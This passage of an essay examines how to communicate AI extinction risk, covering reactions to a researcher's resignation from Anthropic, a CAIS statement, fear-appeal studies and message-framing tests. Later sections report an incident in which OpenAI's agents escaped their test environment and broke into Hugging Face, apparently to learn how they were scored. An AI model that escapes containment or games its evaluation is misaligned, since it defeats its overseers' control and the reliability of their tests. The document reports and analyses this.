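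Coxon's other claims were narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

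Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that AI developers think extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post by paddo (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

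*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, says that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills put the resignation post at over 115 million views by Wednesday evening. It is safer to speak of views than of people, because X can count the same person more than once, and someone who scrolls past a post has not necessarily read it. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill that would temporarily halt AI development and outlaw superintelligence. Seymour would treat the warning as a boast, but Sanders treated it as a confession, stressing that "the very people building this technology" had admitted the danger.

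### What giving up the shares proves

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. Researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety had mostly worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which might rise if people took his warning as hype but would surely fall if governments did what he wanted.

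Giving up money is good evidence against reporting bias, because few people would give up so much to say something they did not believe, but it is no evidence against knowledge bias. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this point in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel at first accepted the story that Coxon was a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. He then concluded that Coxon had feared AI long before joining either company and had belonged to an organised movement that shared this fear. This movement, effective altruism, tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the most neglected dangers. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

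If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it appeared to be. Someone who feared AI before working on it for three years, and still feared it afterward, is a weaker witness than someone who became afraid because of the work. But the same history makes the marketing explanation less likely, since Coxon would have held his views before any AI company paid him.

Knowledge bias could also explain part of what Marks said about senior staff. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism. Seniority at Anthropic may therefore partly reflect how worried people were when they joined. People who think AI is an ordinary technology have less reason to work at a company founded on the opposite belief, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their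 views independently.

Hubinger's reply is harder to dismiss as publicity. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved it. A company that wanted to look both powerful and safe would not have chosen to announce that it had no plan. A critic could point out that the reply did the company no visible harm, given how investors behaved two months later, but Hubinger could hardly have known that in September.

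Hall also asked security experts about the incidents that worried Coxon, including the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits considered the recent cases mostly security failures, and thought better security might be the most achievable first step. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried, because thousands of AI agents working together might eventually get through any defence. Neither claimed to know whether superintelligence would kill everyone. A speaker can be an expert on the July break-in without having any special knowledge of what will happen in 2035, and so can someone who trains AI models.

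Coxon's language was inconsistent. He told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", but in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. A scientist without his record would have had difficulty regaining credibility after making that comparison.

### "Not a safe AI company"

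On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that such systems could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

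*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) details these charges. CAIS says that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped its commitments to pause development even if competitors did not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed and making its competitors compete on safety too. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to that vision.

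About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Pinker and Marcus, who both object to talk of doom, also signed, as did Dietterich, who had refused to answer a survey about extinction because of its slant. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) nevertheless opens with the words "Experts agree".

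They could all sign because the text leaves open whether Anthropic's warnings are true. Soares believes the company sees a real danger and is moving towards it anyway. Someone who thinks the danger is hype can read the same sentences as a complaint about false advertising. In 2023 CAIS used the names of company heads, including Amodei's, to show that concern about extinction was respectable. Three years later it told the public that Anthropic uses safety as a brand.

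Campaigners often cite people like Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, to show that even the builders are afraid. But someone who hears from the same campaigners that Anthropic's safety talk is branding may ignore Hubinger as well. Campaigners can reasonably say that an employee's admission that there is no plan deserves more belief than a company's claim to be careful, since only the claim helps the company. However, a slogan about an unsafe company leaves out this argument, which takes some explaining.

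Some safety researchers do not want to share Anthropic's reputation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

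### How certain should a speaker sound?

Hubinger put the risk at "more than 10%", while MIRI's leaders are close to certain of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. A speaker who agrees with MIRI has to choose between saying that catastrophe is nearly certain and reporting that experts disagree widely and mostly give much lower figures.

MIRI's case for stating its view rests on honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares would be hiding what they believe if they presented themselves as neutral guides to other people's views. In a June 2025 essay, Soares urged everyone who worries about AI to say plainly what they believe, without embarrassment. He and Yudkowsky are nearly certain about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, but much less certain that someone will. Audiences can easily miss that condition and hear an unconditional prediction.

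The case against giving only one's own confident view is that other experts' views are among the most useful things a speaker can tell listeners who cannot judge the argument themselves. Someone who hears only from Soares will not learn that the median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5%. Confidence is also risky for the speaker. In a 2007 mock-trial study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people believed a witness who was confident about everything more than one who was unsure about some things. When both turned out to have made a mistake, and the cautious witness had been unsure about that point, people believed the cautious witness more.

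Speakers lose little trust when they give numerical ranges, and may lose none when they give probabilities. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) gave people advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. People preferred advisers who sounded confident, but they did not think less of advice given as a probability. An adviser could therefore say "I'm confident that there is a 70% chance" without losing trust. Jakob Jensen (2008) found that readers trusted cancer researchers more when news reports included the researchers' own doubts about their work.

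Disagreement among experts is more damaging, as Smithson's work on conflicting sources suggested. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found the same pattern when they reviewed dozens of experiments in 2020. This is awkward for anyone who wants to report the range of opinion about AI, but leaving the disagreement out would still be wrong. Opponents will mention it anyway, and Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion research found that messages that raised opposing arguments and answered them were more credible and persuasive than one-sided ones. Messages that mentioned the arguments without answering them did worse.

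So a speaker from MIRI would probably do best to present their view as their own, say that most researchers put the risk much lower, and explain why they disagree. Hubinger did part of this by writing "I personally think". But none of these experiments concerned extinction, and people may react differently to a speaker who is nearly certain that everyone will die.

A speaker's style can also make people suspicious. In *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024), a former English teacher who had joined MIRI's staff described how hard it was to find a voice there. In the discussion below the essay, one worry was that engaging prose looks like salesmanship. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people learn over their lives to recognise persuasion techniques and become wary when they notice one. But hardly anyone finishes a dull text. Vivid writing about how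 AI systems are trained probably arouses less suspicion than vivid writing about how everyone dies, because readers can check an account of training against other sources.

### Who pays for the warnings

Some critics think the public would hardly worry about extinction if wealthy donors had not paid people to talk about it. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy money was supporting AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Goertzel's account of Coxon is similar. He describes the publicity as the work of a network with a "well-honed media manipulation playbook".

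In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, a small nonprofit, coins worth about $665 million at the time. A few donors have paid for much of the field's research, training and policy work, and some of the groups they support now pay video makers. People who depend on these donors have a reason to keep believing in the danger, just as AI company employees have a reason to keep building.

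Donors such as Open Philanthropy helped spread the belief that AI is dangerous, but they did not invent it. They started giving money because they had already accepted the argument. They also avoided publicity for about a decade, which suggests they were not trying to manufacture public alarm. Both sides have rich backers, so having them doesn't show who is right. Goertzel also has a stake in the debate, because he has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level abilities.

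The donors' financial interests don't fit the accusation neatly either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, joined it. Although someone who believes the marketing criticism could say that these investors profit from fear, the Future of Life Institute and CAIS, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, both condemned Anthropic on the eve of its flotation, when bad publicity could most damage the share price.

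Campaigners are easier to discredit when the audience does not know who funds them. Listeners can take a donor into account if the speaker tells them about it, but if they hear about it from an opponent, they will wonder what else the speaker left out.

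## Do frightening messages persuade?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly about smoking, disease and road safety. Some researchers concluded that fear appeals persuade people, while others concluded that they put people off.

### Two judgements

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) states that people who hear a warning make up to two judgements.

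People who hear a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. Witte gives the example of radon. In 1988 American health officials urged some 80 million households to test for it, and the test was cheap and simple. Few people responded, because they thought radon was not very serious and assumed their own homes had less than average.

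If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear it, which Witte calls controlling the danger. A fearful person who thinks it is too late to prevent skin cancer can only control the fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

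In this model, the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they act or stop paying attention. A moderately confident person becomes more willing to act as a warning gets more frightening, up to what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. The danger then suddenly seems too large, and they give up.

Witte thought that people tend to see dreaded and unfamiliar hazards, such as reactor accidents and radioactive waste, as serious threats they can do little about. If superintelligence is such a hazard, warnings of extinction should mostly produce denial and avoidance.

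But the model doesn't fit collective dangers well. Witte's examples of controlling fear include denying that a nuclear accident could happen, but also angry protests by people who live beside a reactor. A group like PauseAI sees protest as a way of controlling the danger. Wearing sunscreen is clearly different from refusing to think about cancer, but when the remedy is political, people can disagree about which reactions control the danger and which only control fear.

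### What the experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one or none. The first group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour were, on average, 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the message recommended. This effect is fairly small and means that the average person in the first group was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the second group.

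Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfire and found none. Messages that told people the recommended response would work, or that they could carry it out, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages that said neither still had a positive effect of 0.21. These assurances therefore seem to help, as Witte expected. Predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death also failed.

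Highly frightening messages were, on average, about as persuasive as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that compared them, though results varied widely. Campaigners who have already explained that AI could kill everyone would therefore probably persuade few more people by describing how it could happen.

Other researchers think most of these experiments are too weak to test Witte's model. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) accepted only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31, but not when it was low. Six studies are few, but they test the model more directly than the larger collection does.

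The two findings conflict less than they appear to. People who see an anti-smoking message that omits efficacy information still know that smokers can quit. Omitting that information is different from making people feel helpless, which researchers rarely try, probably because they consider it unethical. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found that the message cast doubt on its own recommendation in only 17 of 158 comparisons. These messages did not clearly backfire, but the evidence is thin. People who hear that AI could kill everyone have no familiar remedy in mind, so a warning that offers none may leave them feeling more helpless than a health message that omits efficacy information.

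Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of efficacy. Frightening messages had an effect size of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the recommended response worked, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it worked. Telling people they could carry out the response made no clear difference. However, only one of the 84 papers varied that reassurance by itself, so it may be poorly tested rather than ineffective.

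### Why health is a doubtful guide

About 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. A smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, even if nobody else does, but a person can't escape extinction from AI by acting alone. Efficacy therefore also depends on whether enough other people will act and whether governments will listen, neither of which a speaker can promise.

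Fear appeals also worked better for one-off acts such as vaccination (average effect 0.43) than for habits such as exercise (0.21). Signing a petition is a one-off act, but campaigning for a treaty takes years. Most of the samples were university students. The average effect was 0.34 for them and 0.14 for the general population, though the difference could be due to chance.

Two analyses that share many of the same studies rank topics in opposite orders, so neither is much help in predicting how well frightening messages would work on a new topic such as AI. Environmental messages might seem a closer match for AI, since one person can do little about pollution. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06 for environmental messages and 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for the environment and society and 0.16 for cancer prevention.

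Fear could also change opinions about AI more easily than it changes health habits, which may favour AI campaigners. Quitting smoking is hard, while telling a pollster that one supports regulation takes almost no effort. But people whose opinions change might not do anything more.

### Fear and hope about AI

Johanna Roniger tested emotional appeals about AI for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The frightening article described only the dangers. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

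Participants then reported their emotions and answered questions about AI, some of them taken from 2023 polls.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What went with a higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fearful article raised it most, then mixed, then hopeful | Feeling afraid and finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, with no clear difference between them | Believing regulation would work, finding the article credible and feeling afraid |
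| Support for a six-month pause | Fearful article raised it most | Feeling afraid; people who felt hopeful were less supportive |
| Intention to learn more or discuss the risks | Fearful and hopeful articles raised it slightly | Feeling either emotion strongly |

The fearful article changed some readers' views substantially. Of those who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share giving the lowest rating was a third of that in the control group. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which might have reduced its effect.

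The hopeful article raised perceived risk least but, more surprisingly, produced the highest average support for a regulator, although its lead could be due to chance. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, and this belief seemed to matter even more for support than fear did, which agrees with the health research on response efficacy. Asking for a pause is different, because hope that people are already solving the problem is a reason not to stop AI development.

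Roniger asked readers to treat the findings with caution. She wrote all the articles, and because there was only one for each emotion, some other difference between them could explain the results. She also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. People were randomly assigned an article, but how they felt about it and whether they believed in regulation were not assigned, so the last column of the table shows associations rather than causes. The study measured intentions, not whether anyone later read or talked about AI.

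*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on whether EU rules were adequate were among the strongest predictors of their support for legal requirements on AI. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests that some people who fear AI may not ask for new laws because they think the current ones are enough.

### Vivid stories

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, on whether stories about individual victims cause more concern than statistics do. In the experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others described the scale of the problem in numbers.

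People were more concerned after reading any of the stories, but slightly more so when the story had an individual victim (a coefficient of 0.06). This difference seemed to arise because readers found those stories more vivid. Their sense of control over the risk explained almost none of it. Everyone read a story, so some of the general rise in concern may have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted.

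Most of the stories came from news reports of harms that had already happened, and none was about extinction. The most compelling one, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in an imagined future. Readers can apparently picture a danger that doesn't exist yet. The harder problem is that extinction has no single victim, and a story about one person's death could easily leave readers worried about nerve agents instead of superintelligence. This is one reason Trippenbach and colleagues would rather talk about nearer harms.

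Personal testimony has helped with other risks. Bartsch, Bürgel and Frey (2026), in *Empathy in Environmental Risk Communication*, showed homeowners videos about storms and hail, some of which included people whose homes were damaged. These testimonials made viewers feel more empathy, and those who felt more empathy were more inclined to protect their own homes. This may not carry over to existential risk from AI, because homeowners can protect themselves by reinforcing a roof, and the people in the videos had survived to describe the storm.

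### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI coverage often object to language that makes a system sound like a person, such as saying that it "thinks" or "decides". They worry that readers will overestimate what AI can do and fear it more, or trust it too much. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 718 Americans, who read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version of the chatbot text said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

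The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other. Campaigners probably need not worry much about the immediate effect of an occasional "the AI wants" on people's fear. The experiment does not show what happens after years of such language, and it did not test claims that an AI system wants to kill people.

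Hou and colleagues also gave 97 other people extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which they called the "Doomsday" text. There was very strong evidence that these readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative, and strong evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their minds about whether humans might lose control, which is the belief campaigners most want to change. That may be partly because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading. This text had no control group, so the changes could have other causes, such as readers giving the answers they thought the researchers expected.

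Campaigners who want a worldwide halt may welcome the loss of confidence that testing can make AI safe, but those who want governments to require such tests have weakened belief in their own proposal.

All 815 participants in these experiments were Americans from a paid online panel, whose members tend to differ from the wider public in age and education.

### Stories about one's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues built a system that goes beyond vivid stories about other people by helping participants write stories about themselves. Each participant first answered questions about their life. The system used the answers to write an opening, which the participant then continued, accepting or rejecting the system's suggestions. For example, people in the science funding experiment imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants.

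The first experiment had 1,007 participants and the second, on satellite cybersecurity, had 894. In each experiment, some participants read a ready-made story, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with the unrelated writing, the personal stories made the risk feel much closer in both experiments, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. Support for satellite security rose by 0.67. Support for science funding rose by 0.10, which could have been due to chance.

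Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected opinions on satellites to move more because the subject divides people less. They also asked two questions about science funding but seven, more sensitive ones about satellites, so the gap may partly reflect better measurement. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their views more, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs.

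The method might work for AI risk, since few people know much about superintelligence. But satellite security has an obvious remedy, more spending, and the questions were about that spending. A participant who imagined their own death in an AI catastrophe would have no obvious remedy to support unless the researchers supplied one.

Feeling close to a danger is also no evidence that the danger is likely. To show how easily researchers can change the scenario, Ashkinaze and colleagues include one in which gravity stops working. A campaigner who used the method to warn about extinction would make the risk feel nearer without giving people any better reason to believe in it.

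### Fatalism and the concrete request

None of these AI experiments was designed to measure fatalism, the belief that a disaster will happen whatever anyone does. Practical guides still warn about it. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary from an American university consortium, advises that frightening health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. The larger reviews did not find this effect, so we shouldn't assume that every alarming message about AI stops people from acting. But the six stricter studies suggest that fear does not persuade people who see no way to respond.

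Fear probably helps most with people who haven't taken the danger seriously, provided they also hear of a remedy they find believable. Fatalism is most likely when people hear that AI will kill everyone within a few years, that companies cannot stop racing, and that politicians will not act, because anyone who believes all of this has good reason to think about something else.

A concrete request gives people something to judge besides the threat. After the Chernobyl accident, pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear power stations what they wanted to know. 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. A campaigner could ask people to support a specific bill and explain how it would prevent a dangerous training run. Given what Bigsby and Albarracín found, the explanation may matter more than telling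 people that writing to a representative is easy. The requested action also has to seem adequate for the danger, unlike the letters Carl Sagan suggested writing about nuclear winter.

This advice is difficult for pessimists to follow honestly. MIRI expects its own policy efforts to fail, so it cannot tell people that those efforts will probably succeed. It can say that a worldwide halt would prevent the disaster if governments enforced one, and admit that it doubts they will. Health researchers have had little reason to separate whether a remedy works from whether anyone will use it, because a patient who trusts a vaccine can go and get it. None of these experiments compared the same warning about AI with and without a concrete request, so nobody knows whether belief in the remedy is enough when people doubt that governments will adopt it.

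## Should communicators speak of extinction or of nearer harms?

A campaigner who wants governments to control AI more tightly can begin with human extinction, lost jobs, or a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. Researchers call this choice of which aspect of an issue to put first "framing". Professional advice tends to favour harms that people can already see. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends concrete, real-life examples, especially of harm to marginalised communities. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* similarly advises activists to show how AI affects "people's material lives".

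### Eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It ran the test with the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the three organisations, wrote up the results.

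The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message about three times.

This method is maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks, and MaxDiff prevents this by making people choose between messages. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. In this invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

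| Invented message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | (30 − 15) / 100 = 0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | (20 − 30) / 100 = −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | (10 − 45) / 100 = −0.35 |

In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had more similar scores than those on any other theme, so the wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst than as best, and existential risk came last.

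Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could greatly lower its average. Participants particularly disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero.

The ranking also varied with age and politics. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

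### What a ranking cannot show

The four scores in the invented example add up to zero, as they would for any four messages, because everyone who picks a best message also has to pick a worst one. Even if each message could persuade anyone to sign a petition, people would still have to call one of them the least compelling, and it would get a negative score. The table could look the same if none of the messages persuaded anybody.

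In the October test, Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but the test lacked a comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether messages about extinction fail. Roniger's experiment had a control group, and its frightening article about AI catastrophe increased support for a pause.

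Participants also only predicted what would move them, without having to sign anything. The Seismic Foundation's own focus groups give a reason to doubt these predictions. Participants in those groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A theme can also rank first because people already worry about it, and another message may then add little. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which researchers randomly told Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. People told that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was distant. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

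The middling result for weapons of mass destruction suggests another reason extinction did badly. A message about such weapons also describes a catastrophe, but people can picture how it would happen. The extinction messages may have done badly because they were vague, rather than because of the scale of the harm. However, Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world security at the time helped the weapons theme, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

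The test also dates from October 2025, before campaigners could point to AI agents that had attacked another company, and before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By September 2026, warnings from AI company insiders were reaching people who don't normally follow the subject. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder read them on social media while walking home from her children's school and stopped in the street. For a parent like Kinder, a warning about extinction is also a warning about children, so a test that makes the two themes compete cannot measure the effect of a message that combines them.

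### A second test puts extinction last

A 2026 trial provides stronger evidence against leading with extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for the research, describes a plan to randomly assign people to read about different harms, then measure what they say they would do and whether they take real steps such as signing a petition.

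The argument about AI's environmental impact made people most willing to act, and the argument about extinction again came last, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives index scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

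The index probably measures each argument against the most successful one, since the top score is exactly 100. A score of 14 would then mean that the extinction argument did much worse than the environmental one, but not that it had no effect. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in the British one. A campaigner who read only one of these studies could easily choose the wrong theme.

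Social Change Lab also found that anger predicted action better than fear or anxiety. This may help explain the result for extinction, because it is easier to be angry with a company that drains the local reservoir than with a future superintelligence. But the researchers did not induce anger experimentally, so people who were already inclined to protest may simply get angry more easily.

The Climate Emergency Fund was one of Social Change Lab's funders in the year before the lab proposed the trial, and has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to bias the result, but the finding that environmental arguments work best still fits a climate funder's interests.

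*UK Compass*, a June 2026 study of British voters, presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires, a theme that neither test included. Of the framings it tested, only this one appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative, though this was again a choice between messages. The theme is closer to existential risk than jobs are, because it concerns who decides what companies build.

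### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, the research company Engagious tried to make catastrophic risk believable to Americans on both the left and the right. It held two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The sessions were "dial tests", in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show which passages they like.

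The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

That same month, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in August and found that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. This resembles Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with the sensor reporting its score, but the agents were far less capable than the system he had in mind.

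For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three company heads in its script with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. Listeners who distrust company heads have good reason to respond to the incident instead, because it harmed OpenAI's reputation and they don't have to take a chief executive's word for the danger.

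However, Engagious changed more than one thing in the script between July and August. It replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber, which participants did not believe of themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are small, and news reports may have affected the August participants too. Engagious describes the effect but does not publish scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large it was.

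Some participants may also have concluded more from the incident than it supports. It shows that developers can lose control of AI agents for a time, but not that such agents could defeat humanity. The security experts who discussed the case with Hall disagreed about how much it revealed beyond poor security, and a fair script would mention this.

Participants in Engagious's August study kept bringing up films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that science fiction makes an AI takeover seem like fantasy. Engagious thinks these references may have helped by giving people something familiar to compare the danger with. But Engagious had raised the subject in its script, so it is unclear whether the comparison helped or participants were just responding to the script.

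Engagious recommends a message that starts with present problems involving jobs and children, then describes the Hugging Face incident, a real case of AI agents behaving dangerously. The message then says that AI could threaten humanity, and ends with specific remedies. No group heard the same material with extinction first, so the focus groups cannot show that this order works better than another.

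Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that governments would enforce them. A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is possible. MIRI cannot assume the same about the worldwide halt it wants. However, some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

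### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage even when they persuade people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are "not constructive". The critics argue that if attention is limited, people who worry about superintelligence will worry less about biased algorithms and misinformation.

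Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second had equal numbers of participants from the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of *The New York Times*.

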